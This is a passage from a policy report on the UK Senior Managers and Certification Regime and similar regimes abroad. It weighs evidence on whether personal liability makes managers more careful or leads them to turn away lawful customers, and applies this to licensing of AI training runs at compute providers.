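A law that made providers check licences would also have to specify whom it covers. Haider argued that only the institution was responsible, but he lost because Congress had included officers and employees in the penalty clause. If a training-licence law named only "the provider" and had no such clause, the same argument might well succeed.

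## How does the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime assign responsibility in advance?

Under the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), a financial firm must tell its regulators in advance which senior person is responsible for each important part of the business, so the regulators already know whom to question when something goes wrong. In the MoneyGram and U.S. Bank cases, the US authorities identified a responsible person only after a failure, and that person could then dispute whether the law covered their job.

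The regime started with banks in March 2016 and had spread to most regulated financial firms by 2021. Two authorities run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The regime does not cover compute providers and affects them only through their customers. For example, a bank manager who is responsible for outside suppliers also has to supervise the bank's cloud provider.

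### What the regime was built to fix

Before 2016, British regulators approved people for important jobs at banks but had no exact record of what each person was responsible for. This made it hard to blame anyone for the 2008 financial crisis. The lender HBOS needed a rescue that year, but the regulator fined only one of its senior executives, Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending, who paid £500,000 in 2012. The regulator also tried to fine John Pottage, who ran UBS's British wealth management business, £100,000 for being too slow to order a full review of weak controls, but a tribunal decided in 2012 that it had not proved his conduct unreasonable.

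In 2013, after traders at several banks had rigged an important interest rate, a parliamentary commission on banking standards found that senior bankers escaped blame by saying they had not known what was happening or that a committee had made the decision. The commission called this an "accountability firewall" and recommended that banks assign each important responsibility to one named person. Parliament put most of the scheme into law that December.

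HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that Parliament wrote detailed requirements into the statute because confidence in financial supervision was low after the crisis. The regulators can change their own rules but cannot drop a requirement that Parliament imposed, so the current reforms need a new Act.

### The parts of the regime

A senior management function is a job that the regulators consider senior enough to carry personal responsibility. These jobs include chief executive, finance director, head of risk, head of internal audit, and chair of the board. They also include head of compliance and money laundering reporting officer, so somebody with Haider's job at a British bank would be a senior manager. A catch-all function applies to executives with overall responsibility for an area that no other function covers.

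Another function covers people at a parent company who have significant influence over the British firm. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the authority may identify such a person itself if the firm has not done so, and the firm should then apply for approval without delay. This makes it harder for a foreign head office to make decisions for which only its local managers are held responsible.

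Candidates normally need regulatory approval before they start one of these jobs. The firm first checks that the candidate is "fit and proper", which means honest, competent and financially sound. The regulators then have three months to decide. The PRA's median decision time fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later.

Each application comes with a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the person will be in charge of. The firm must update it when the job changes. A responsibilities map covers the whole firm, showing who reports to whom and how the individual statements fit together. A supervisor can use the map to find a task that nobody is responsible for, or one that two managers each believe the other is doing.

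These documents must cover every prescribed responsibility in the regulators' rulebooks that applies to the firm, and the firm must assign each one to a senior manager. These responsibilities include defending against financial crime, safeguarding clients' assets and, for banks, complying with the outsourcing rules. Banks and the largest non-bank firms must also make a senior manager responsible for each remaining business area.

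In the case of the undersized licence, no one at the provider had the job of comparing the licence with the chip order. Had the provider kept these documents, with a prescribed responsibility for licence checks, one named executive would have been accountable for that comparison before the order arrived. This would not have guaranteed that the executive saw both the licence and the order.

The certification regime covers employees, such as traders and financial advisers, who are not senior managers but whose work could significantly harm the firm or its customers. Their employer, rather than the regulators, must assess them every year and certify that they are fit and proper.

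Finally, conduct rules apply to almost everyone except ancillary staff such as cleaners and receptionists. Employees must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. They must be open with the regulators, treat customers fairly and observe proper standards in the market. Senior managers have four extra rules:

- They must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control.
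- They must take reasonable steps to ensure that it complies with regulatory requirements.
- They must delegate only to suitable people, and then oversee how those people do the work.
- They must tell the regulators anything of which the regulators would reasonably expect notice.

### The duty of responsibility

A statement of responsibilities doesn't make a senior manager liable for everything that goes wrong in the area it describes. Under the statutory duty of responsibility, the regulator has to show four things before it can punish the manager:

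- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The person was a senior manager at the time.
- The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
- The person did not take the steps that somebody in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The statements and maps supply most of the evidence for the third point. The fourth point is the reasonable-steps test, which the statute does not define further.

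The regulators have published guidance on what they look for. The PRA's supervisory statement on accountability in banking gives examples of steps a manager might take, such as reviewing the business area when starting the job, setting up procedures and checking that staff follow them, questioning what staff report, getting expert advice, and making sure the control staff have enough resources. The FCA's guidance on its conduct rules gives examples of failure, such as allowing a business to expand without assessing the risks, monitoring unusually profitable activity too lightly, accepting a subordinate's implausible explanation without testing it, and losing interest in a problem after delegating it.

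LaFontaine would have had trouble with several of these, particularly the one about resources. But the regulators also take a manager's circumstances into account. The PRA considers how long the manager had been in the job and how much time they had to act. When a firm complained that it was unreasonable to hold a temporary stand-in to the same standard as a permanent manager, the PRA pointed to these factors and still applied the conduct rules to stand-ins.

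Parliament originally made the test much harsher. Under the 2013 Act, when a firm broke a rule, the senior manager in charge of that area was guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Critics called this a presumption of guilt. Banks lobbied against it, and some lawyers doubted it was compatible with the right to a fair trial. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop the presumption, and a 2016 Act replaced it with the present duty before the regulators had used the original test against anyone.

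The burden of proof matters most when the records are poor. Suppose a manager says she asked her staff about a suspicious contract and got a sensible answer, but nobody wrote anything down. She would probably have lost under the presumption, whereas under the present duty the regulator has to find evidence that she did not ask. The presumption would have given managers a stronger reason to document their work, but some who had done that work properly would have been punished.

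Automation may make it harder for managers to show that they took reasonable steps. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, found that no respondent wanted to change the SM&CR's model of accountability, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The review described the regime as a safeguard against firms that pursue growth above all else and treat penalties as one more expense. However, it identified a problem where an AI system acts within set limits and a human only monitors it. The responsible manager would probably be easy to name, but might find it hard to prove that anyone had meaningful control. The review called for more guidance from the regulator, which a parliamentary committee had already demanded. The same problem could arise at a compute provider that let software decide which training runs its staff should examine.

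The 2013 Act also created a crime for senior managers who cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors must show that the manager took a decision, agreed to it or failed to prevent it, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. The manager's conduct must also have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected, and the decision must have caused the failure. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. No one appears to have faced trial for the offence since it came into force in March 2016, and most misconduct falls outside it because the bank must fail.

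### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The case closest to a compute provider's situation is that of Carlos Abarca, who relied on another company's assurances as chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform. Its main supplier for the project was SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell.

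The data arrived safely, but the platform failed immediately, disrupting telephone, online and mobile banking and all of TSB's branches. According to the Bank of England, a significant proportion of customers had problems at first, and TSB did not return to normal until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress.

Abarca held the prescribed responsibility for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and managed the relationship with the supplier. Before the move, he assured the board that the supplier was ready. The PRA found three failures behind that assurance:

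- He did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing whether the supplier had the ability and capacity to do the work.
- He did not ensure that TSB got enough assurance from the supplier that it was ready to operate the new platform.
- He did not think hard enough about whether to investigate further before reassuring the board.

In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for breaking the conduct rule on reasonable steps to ensure compliance, after a 30 per cent discount from £116,600 for settling. The two regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. Abarca's fine was about 0.17 per cent of TSB's, a proportion between LaFontaine's and Haider's. The regulators appear to have fined no other individual at TSB.

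Abarca's fault was to pass on an assurance that TSB had not tested well enough, whereas Haider was accused of failing to act on evidence of crime. Abarca's case is therefore a better guide than MoneyGram to what might happen to an honest executive at a compute provider, such as one who told the chief executive that a customer's licence covered a run because the customer had said so. Because of his prescribed responsibility, Abarca also could not plausibly argue that supervising the supplier was somebody else's job.

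The Bank of England warns firms not to treat outsourcing within their own group as inherently less risky. By analogy, an executive whose company both develops AI models and owns the data centre could not safely rely on a colleague's word that a training run was licensed.

Still, Abarca settled, so no tribunal decided how much checking would have been enough. TSB was also buying a service and could insist on evidence before going ahead, whereas a compute provider is selling one and may lose customers if its questions become too intrusive.

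### Few fines, and different kinds of fault

By September 2020, four and a half years after the regime began, the FCA had opened 34 investigations into senior managers under the SM&CR and imposed one fine, on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays.

In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising the recruitment of a senior employee whom its chief executive, Jes Staley, knew. Staley told the bank's security staff to find out who had written one of them. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, but he kept his job.

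The second case concerned Staley's friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2019 Barclays told the FCA, in a letter Staley had approved, that the two did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in 2015. The FCA concluded that both statements were misleading. In October 2023 it announced a £1.8 million fine and a ban from senior jobs in finance, which Staley challenged. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

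Managers can learn little about reasonable steps from either Staley decision, because in both he was punished for his own conduct. Abarca's case concerned supervision, as did that of Iain Hunter, a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank. The PRA fined Hunter about £119,000 in 2025 over weak controls at the bank. Because there are so few supervision cases, managers have little guidance beyond the regulators' own lists of examples.

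Counts of all fines on individuals overstate how much enforcement there has been under the regime. The FCA's yearly lists of fines include insider traders, who may never have worked for a regulated firm, and people whose misconduct predates the regime. Steven Smith of Sonali Bank, for example, paid his fine in October 2016, after the SM&CR had begun, for earlier conduct under the old rules.

The most recent official figures on the regime mostly concern its administration. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) announced that it had decided 99.7 per cent of applications within the three-month limit, and that the PRA had done so for all of its own. The announcement doesn't count investigations or fines. Studies of managers' behaviour are more useful than counts of fines, because a low number of fines could mean either that managers became more careful or that regulators found cases difficult to prove.

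### The 2026 reforms

The government and the two regulators want to halve the SM&CR's burden on firms without weakening individual accountability. They are doing this in two stages because the larger changes need legislation.

The regulators published the first set of rules on 22 April 2026. Most took effect two days later, and changes to reporting followed on 10 July, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). Previously, a stand-in could fill an unexpected senior manager vacancy for up to 12 weeks, by which time the firm needed the regulator's approval. Now the firm only has to apply for approval within the 12 weeks. Several firms asked for about twice as long, but the PRA refused because it feared they would stop planning for departures.

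Firms also have up to six months to report changes to statements and maps, and need to send only the latest version (HFW, 2026). This saves paperwork, but the regulators' record of who is responsible can now be six months out of date. An employee with several overlapping roles no longer needs a certificate for each, which the FCA expects to cut the number of certified roles by about 15 per cent. Simmons & Simmons dismisses the first stage as "tweaks".

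The second stage depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. It would remove the certification regime and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the statute. It would also let the regulators decide which senior managers need approval and which a firm can appoint by notifying them. The deadline for approval would fall from three months to two. The Bill moved to the House of Commons in September and appeared to be at committee stage as of 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

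In October 2026 the regulators opened consultations on using these powers to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Employers would still have to check that these staff were competent and suitable. For most staff below senior level, employers would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in dismissal or a final written warning.

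*Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (Norman, 2026) reports that senior managers in non-executive roles would no longer need approval in advance, but core executives would still need it. Managers whom a firm only had to notify to the regulator would still owe the duty of responsibility and have to follow the conduct rules.

The FCA estimates that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53 per cent of what they spend complying with the regime. That implies a current cost of roughly £430 million a year. The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to bring in the changes in the second half of 2027 if Parliament passes the Bill.

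Most of the 58 organisations and individuals who responded to the Treasury's consultation welcomed the end of statutory certification. Large firms described thousands of annual assessments that took up the time of managers and personnel staff. Several said the certificate had become a formality that added little to their own records. A small minority said that certification makes people below the top level feel individually accountable, and that standards might slip at smaller firms without it. Most respondents were financial firms and their trade associations, which would save money from its end, so their support is weak evidence that certification achieved nothing.

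The change to approvals has drawn sharper warnings. Some respondents told the Treasury that firms might appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, for example from a group's headquarters. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* also fear that unsuitable managers could be appointed. The FCA accepts that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. The government's answer is a power to require particular firms to seek approval for roles that other firms could fill by notification.

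The reforms therefore mostly remove checks made before anything has gone wrong. They keep the named responsibilities and the penalties for managers who fail to take reasonable steps. But regulators may find it harder to build a case later if they know less about a manager's appointment and have an older record of the manager's duties.

The regulators are extending the regime while simplifying it. Simmons & Simmons report that it will apply in full, with small modifications, to companies that the FCA authorises to deal in cryptoassets. Some argued that their business was too global for the regime to fit. The FCA was not persuaded, and expects their heads of compliance and money laundering reporting officers to be based in the UK. Large cloud companies could make the same argument, but the FCA's response suggests that a determined regulator need not accept it.

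The government has decided not to apply the regime to stock exchanges and clearing houses for now. Opponents had argued that staff there have little scope or incentive to take risks, and that other countries do not impose similar standards.

### Ireland, Australia and Singapore

Other countries have copied the idea of naming responsible people in advance, but they differ on what happens to a manager who fails.

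| Country | Start for banks | Approval before appointment | Fine on a manager for not taking reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | March 2016 | Required; notification proposed for some roles | Yes, with no statutory maximum |
| Ireland | July 2024 for executives | Required for senior roles | Yes, up to €1 million |
| Australia | March 2024, replacing a scheme from 2018 | Registration only | No direct fine, but possible disqualification and loss of deferred pay |
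| Singapore | September 2021 | Not under the guidelines, though other laws require it for some posts | No |

Ireland's regime is the most similar to the British one. Senior executives have statements of responsibilities and a legal duty to take reasonable steps, and the firm keeps a responsibilities map. The 2023 Act that created the regime also allowed the Central Bank of Ireland to pursue individuals for their own misconduct without first proving a case against the firm. That would matter if a small compute provider went bankrupt before the authorities had finished investigating it.

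Australia requires banks, insurers and pension funds to register their "accountable persons" with the regulators. These people must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain financial laws. The government considered fining those who fell short, then left the penalty out of the final legislation. A person who helps the firm break the law can still be fined. The main sanctions for a failure of supervision are disqualification and the loss of bonuses. The firm must hold back a large part of these bonuses for at least four years.

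Singapore relies on guidelines from its central bank, which expects financial firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions and to make those managers accountable for their staff. Breaking the guidelines is not an offence, but a firm that does so may get a worse risk assessment and closer supervision. The pressure on an individual manager therefore comes mainly from the employer.

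The United States has no equivalent regime for its banks. Several firms told the Treasury that candidates from abroad, particularly Americans, are reluctant to take senior jobs in Britain because of individual accountability. They also blamed slow approvals and British rules on deferring bonuses, so it is unclear how many candidates personal liability alone would have put off.

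## Does personal exposure make managers more careful?

Most senior bankers in the UK and Australia report that managers became more careful once named people were accountable for each part of the business. There is much less evidence about what banks did. The best study, of New England in the 1860s and 1870s, found that bankers took fewer risks when their families had more to lose. There appears to be no comparable study of compute providers.

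### What Australian bankers reported

Australia's 2018 Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), like the rules that have since replaced it, made banks register their "accountable persons" and defer part of these people's bonuses. Banks also had to write down what each person was responsible for. Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR* explains that the scheme relied mainly on a bank's own board to impose financial consequences. An executive who failed was therefore more likely to lose a bonus than to face a penalty from the regulator.

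*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews across 15 organisations. It found that senior executives felt more accountable under the regime and managed risks more actively and diligently as a result. According to Banking Day, accountable persons said they delegated in a more structured way and spent more time checking the work they answered for. Sixty-five per cent of respondents reported a better organisational culture.

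*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) also reports less groupthink in committees, because members knew that an individual would have to answer for the decision. Managers also consulted risk and compliance staff more often. At a compute provider, either change would make somebody more likely to notice that a licence didn't cover the full chip order.

However, the choice of interviewees may have made the results look better than they were. Macquarie University's *Risk Governance*, a set of conference slides on the project, describes the 41 interviewees as executives in risk, compliance and assurance, including 18 accountable persons. These executives gained influence under the regime, so they had a reason to like it.

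The study also had no comparison group, and the regime began during a public inquiry into misconduct at Australian banks. Canestrari-Soh believes the regime amplified the banks' response to the scandals of the time. After Westpac's chief executive and chairman lost their jobs in late 2019 over accusations of weak money-laundering controls, other banks reviewed their own controls and spent more on them, though they might have done so without the regime.

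Australia's banking regulator, APRA, reviewed three of the country's four largest banks between December 2019 and February 2020. Its *Implementation of the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR)* (2020) reported that boards were challenging executives more sharply. But the banks differed in how much they knew about the steps each executive was taking, and APRA told all three to monitor this better. The banks had good records of who was responsible for what, but weaker evidence that those people were doing more. APRA was also assessing a scheme that it ran itself.

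### What British managers reported

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on a survey of 140 banks and insurers. Among respondents, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Firms cited, for example, better handovers between senior staff and clearer responsibilities for the board.

The PRA advised caution about the answers because it was asking firms about rules it enforces. A manager who answered "no change" might have seemed to admit carelessness, although some respondents explained that their firms had always emphasised individual accountability.

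The PRA also looked for evidence beyond its own survey. Banks and insurers had cut bonuses over nearly 400 harmful events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not confirm that the SM&CR had added to these cuts. The Banking Standards Board had surveyed employees of its member banks and building societies. The share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019.

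That rise is more convincing than the 94 per cent because it comes from people who watch the managers at work. It is also much smaller than the PRA's survey might suggest. The regime had begun in March 2016, so the first figure may already include some of its effect, and the mix of employees surveyed changed over the period.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious about taking risks. It found less evidence of a change among other staff, according to Mondaq. This matters for hosting companies because the salespeople and engineers who learn most about an order rank well below senior management.

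Later interviews were less favourable. For *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener (2025) interviewed people who had implemented the regime or were personally subject to it, eight years after it began. All appeared to agree that records and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about culture and professionalism. *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener's summary of the research, reports that some interviewees thought managers were making decisions more conscientiously, while others described defensive managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk in case they were blamed.

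These interviews show how insiders see the regime, but not how common each reaction is. Hickman (2022) instead analysed the regime's design and use in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, and concluded that the regime could improve banking culture, but that regulators were sending inconsistent messages and applying it without enough resolve.

### Careful judgement and careful paperwork

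The best-supported finding from the UK is that managers keep better records, which doesn't prove that they make better decisions. A compliance officer who feared a fine might calculate whether using 20,000 chips for 90 days would exceed the customer's licence, or might instead write a memo saying that the customer had confirmed its licence was sufficient. The memo would help the officer in an investigation, but if the run exceeded the licence, the provider would still host it.

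The drawback that Australian bankers mentioned most often in interviews was the work of documenting their reasonable steps. Some of Hickman and Brener's British interviewees also found the SM&CR burdensome and too focused on process. Records still have some safety value, because an officer who has to write down reasons may notice that they are weak, and an investigator can check them later.

Psychologists have tested when accountability improves thinking. In a typical experiment, some participants learn that they will have to explain their judgements to somebody, while others expect no questions. According to slides from Macquarie University, such research has found that accountable people search for more information, pay more attention and anticipate objections.

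A 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that the benefits of accountability depend on the circumstances. People thought hardest when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience. It also helped if they didn't know what the audience wanted to hear, and if the audience cared about how they reached the decision rather than a particular outcome. People who had already committed themselves tended to look for justifications, and those who knew the audience's opinion tended to move towards it.

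These results suggest, by inference, that a compliance officer should have to give reasons for a decision on an order before the provider signs the contract, and to someone other than a chief executive who plainly wants the deal. The officer would then be more likely to think about the order as well as document it. The results also favour a reasonable-steps standard over strict liability, because that standard examines how the officer reached the decision.

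However, more accountability does not always help. Hall (2015) reviewed research published since the late 1990s and found that accountability had both constructive and harmful effects. Hall suggests that the relationship may not be linear, so increasing accountability might improve a manager's work at first and then make it worse.

People may also respond to fines less than the deterrence condition predicts. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) reports an experiment in which teams that each included a manager could cheat in a contest. The experiment varied the size of the fine and whether liability was individual or joint. The form of liability made no significant difference over the first ten rounds.

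In the last ten rounds, joint liability lowered the estimated probability of cheating by about 11 percentage points when fines were high and by almost nothing when they were low. The larger effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.073). Managers cheated about as often with high fines as with low ones. A game like this is a poor model of supervising a data centre, but its results don't support the idea that larger fines automatically make managers behave better.

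### Bankers who stood to lose their wives' money

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) measured what banks did rather than what bankers said about themselves. It studied New England between 1867 and 1880, when shareholders of a failed national bank, including its directors, could have to pay an extra sum from their own wealth, up to the face value of their shares.

A change in marriage law let researchers compare bankers with different amounts at stake. Traditionally, much of a woman's property passed to her husband when they married, and his creditors could take it. During the nineteenth century, American states passed laws that kept a wife's property separate. Bankers who married after such a law had less to lose than those who married before it.

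Two bankers in the same job could face different losses depending on whether they married before or after the law. Suppose each had $10,000 and married a woman with another $10,000, and then both banks failed and creditors claimed $20,000 from each man. The couple who married before the law could lose everything, while the couple who married after it would keep the wife's $10,000.

Banks whose managers had married after a law that lowered the liability of newly married bankers relied more on borrowed money and were slower to admit losses. They also made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that lower liability led to more investment in the surrounding county, which could have offset some of the harm.

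This evidence is stronger than any of the interviews because it measures conduct and its consequences. Bankers who married later were probably younger on average, and younger men may take more risks, but age alone would not easily explain why the effect was larger where liability fell more.

In New England, the more exposed bankers admitted losses sooner, which suggests that personal liability does not always make people hide problems. But those bankers were liable for the losses, so delay could make their position worse. A compliance officer who faces a fine for a past mistake, by contrast, may be safer if nobody finds out.

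Two other differences limit how far the study applies to compute providers. The bankers owned shares in their banks, and they had to pay after a failure even if they had done nothing wrong. They most resembled an owner who runs a small chip-rental company and would be personally liable for its debts. A salaried compliance officer at a large cloud company has less to gain from a risky order and would probably be judged on whether they took reasonable steps.

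### Weaker liability in Nevada

In 2001, Nevada greatly reduced the personal liability of directors and officers of companies incorporated there. Unless a company chose otherwise, they would owe damages only for a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. In *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, Donelson and Yust (2014) found that the market value of the affected companies fell, which suggests that investors expected worse management.

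Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30 to 40 per cent more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, and Barzuza and Smith concluded that Nevada attracted those whose managers wanted protection from liability. The law may therefore have attracted careless managers without making anyone more careless. Eldar (2018), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, disputes that Nevada's law harms shareholders and argues that it may suit some small companies.

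The Nevada evidence is thus weaker than the New England evidence, though more recent. It also concerns harm to shareholders, but a training licence would protect people outside the company, and shareholders might well profit from an unlicensed run.

No published study appears to have done for the SM&CR what Koudijs and colleagues did for New England. Such a study would be difficult because the regime began for all British banks at the same time, leaving none to compare them with. Most smaller financial firms joined only in December 2019, so a researcher could compare them with banks between 2016 and 2019, but an investment adviser and a bank face very different risks. A researcher could also compare British banks with foreign ones, but the UK voted to leave the European Union three months after the regime began, and the vote affected British banks in particular.

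### Are people still willing to take the jobs?

When the SM&CR began, legal and compliance experts said it was discouraging some bankers from taking senior roles and leading others to play down their importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. Compliance officers in the surveys from that time also expected personal liability to drive people away.

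Later studies found less of a problem with recruitment. Most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them recruiting people with the right skills. Hickman and Brener were surprised by how little effect their interviewees saw, and found no support for reports that candidates demanded "danger money". Some interviewees, though, thought personal accountability could deter candidates, particularly for non-executive directorships. In Australia, Canestrari-Soh found little evidence of difficulty recruiting or keeping executives, or of excessive fear and stress.

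These findings come from people who accepted the jobs and firms that filled them. Nobody interviewed the candidates who stayed away. The PRA had no figures to show whether the regime discouraged applicants from outside British finance, but the reluctant Americans whom firms recently described to the Treasury may be examples. Personal liability has clearly not stopped British banks from filling senior posts, but it may have changed who applies.

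### Can rare penalties keep managers careful?

Few managers have paid fines for poor supervision under the SM&CR, and the deterrence condition suggests that such rare penalties should have little effect. In the hosting example, a $100,000 penalty cancelled the compliance officer's gain if the authority caught one case in five. If it caught one in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to deter the officer, far more than Carlos Abarca paid over the TSB migration.

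Yet Australian bankers reported taking more care before the regulator had brought any enforcement action under their accountability regime. They may have overestimated the chance of punishment, or feared their own boards, which could act much faster than a regulator. They may also have worked better because they knew what their job included. A speaker at a New York Fed event made a similar argument, that accountability regimes are mainly a form of corporate governance meant to prevent misconduct and only secondarily a way to punish it.

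No study has separated the effect of clear responsibilities from that of fear, because the British and Australian regimes introduced named responsibilities and personal consequences together. A training-licence law could get much of the benefit without large fines on individuals if managers are more careful mainly because their responsibilities are clear. If the main cause is fear, the law would need occasional penalties to keep the threat believable.

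Some of the effect appears to fade. Hickman and Brener's interviewees thought that firms had made an intense effort when the SM&CR began, and that the regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere. The PRA noted as early as 2020 that the initial nervousness had eased. Canestrari-Soh warned that the Australian effect might weaken as memories of the scandals faded.

Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether the low number of cases meant the regime was failing. They saw enforcement mostly as a signal. If that is right, one well-publicised case may have more effect than several obscure ones, and the response to Westpac's troubles is consistent with this. But more enforcement could also do harm. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* (2022) warns that if managers think enforcement is rigid, firms may turn to box-ticking and treat compliance with the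 rules as proof of a sound culture. Much the same might happen under a regime that never punished anyone, since managers could easily keep doing the paperwork after losing the fear that first made them think about it.

### A provider with a handful of very large customers

The benefit of writing down who is responsible for what should carry over to compute providers better than any other finding here. It doesn't depend on the number of customers, and it addresses the gap in the case of the undersized licence. However, banks in APRA's review found responsibility for technology among the hardest to assign. In February 2020 one of them, ANZ, was still struggling to divide it among executives below the chief executive. Compute providers could have the same difficulty, because nearly everything they do is technology and several teams may control parts of the same cluster.

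Paperwork would be a smaller objection for compute providers than it is for banks. If senior staff spent 200 hours examining the $108 million order, at an assumed cost of $300 an hour, the work would cost $60,000, or less than 0.06 per cent of the price. A bank with millions of customers could never afford to examine each one that closely.

The reassuring findings on recruitment are less likely to apply to compute providers. Some firms told the PRA that they had trouble attracting senior people from information technology and digital services, partly because their skills were in high demand and partly, perhaps, because the regime was unfamiliar. Compute providers recruit from this same group, and the most sought-after engineers could refuse a job with personal liability and find another without it.

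It is also hard to predict from the New England bankers how much more careful a provider's managers would be. A banker makes many loans and can take a little less risk on each, but an executive at a provider may face only a few large decisions each year and would have to be more careful by investigating each customer more thoroughly. With so few decisions, researchers would struggle to tell from the number of unlicensed runs whether personal liability had made any difference, and would have to rely on the managers' own accounts.

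Years might pass without an enforcement case against a compute provider, so any effect that depends on fear could fade faster than in banking. Practice exercises might slow this. National Australia Bank ran an annual exercise with its board based on an invented scenario, and APRA praised its use of such tests. A compute provider could go further by putting a dummy order that exceeds its licence through its own system, without telling the staff who check customers. If they approved it, the provider would learn that its controls had failed, even if the paperwork looked complete.

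## Does personal exposure make them turn away lawful customers?

An authority may punish a compliance officer for approving the wrong order, but seldom for refusing a lawful customer. The officer may respond with over-refusal, turning away lawful customers for fear of approving a guilty one. In banking this is called de-risking, where banks close or deny accounts for whole classes of customer, such as money-transfer shops or charities that work in war zones. Banks certainly do this, but it is much harder to say how much of it comes from personal liability, because fines on the bank and the cost of checking customers also give banks reason to refuse customers.

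### When refusal is the safer choice

An officer who thinks only of their own position will refuse an order when

q × L > g

Here q is the chance that an authority will later punish the officer for accepting the order, L is what the officer would then lose, including the penalty, future earnings and reputation, and g is the officer's own gain from accepting. The rule leaves out the customer's benefit, and it includes the provider's profit only if the provider passes some of it on to the officer.

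Take the $108 million order again, which was worth $27 million to the provider and $20,000 to the compliance officer. Suppose the customer shows a licence but has a complicated ownership structure, and after the usual checks the officer still sees a 10 per cent chance that the run would be unlicensed. With the same one-in-five chance of discovery, q is 2 per cent under strict liability. If the officer stands to lose $2 million, accepting the order costs the officer $40,000 on average and brings in only $20,000, so the officer refuses it.

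The provider would have accepted the customer. Even if it faced a $135 million fine, its expected fine would be $2.7 million, a tenth of its profit. The refusal also hurts the customer, who is lawful in nine cases out of ten.

Whether society loses from a refusal depends on how much harm an unlicensed run would do. If the harm were $100 million, a 10 per cent chance of it would cost $10 million on average, less than the provider's profit alone. If the harm were $10 billion, the officer would be right to refuse. But the officer's calculation would be the same in both cases, because it depends on L and g, not on the harm.

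The table shows how large the personal loss must be before the officer refuses. The percentages in the second column are guesses at how often an authority would punish an officer who had checked the customer properly.

| Fault standard | Chance of punishment once the authority finds the run | Officer refuses a customer with 10% doubt if the loss exceeds | Officer refuses a customer with 2% doubt if the loss exceeds |
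|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | $1 million | $5 million |
| Reasonable steps | 25% | $4 million | $20 million |
| Knowledge | 1% | $100 million | $500 million |

The higher the penalty or the stricter the fault standard, the less suspicious a customer has to be for the officer to refuse. But a loss of just over $100,000 was enough to deter the officer from approving a run that was certainly unlicensed. Under strict liability, any loss between that figure and $1 million would stop that run and still let through the customer who raised 10 per cent doubt.

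The officer can also investigate further, and the provider would pay $60,000 for extra checking to save a $27 million profit. Refusal remains tempting when no further check can settle the doubt, for example because the answer lies in code that the provider cannot see. It is also more tempting when the customer is small, because few executives will ask about a small lost order, while a chief executive who has just lost a $108 million order can put pressure on the officer.

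### Why more reports can tell the authorities less

A nervous officer may prefer to report a customer rather than refuse one. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how this can go wrong when banks must report suspected money laundering. The model follows a single transaction:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it learns whether the transaction looks suspicious or innocent, though appearances are sometimes wrong.
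2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and not how suspicious the bank was. It then decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

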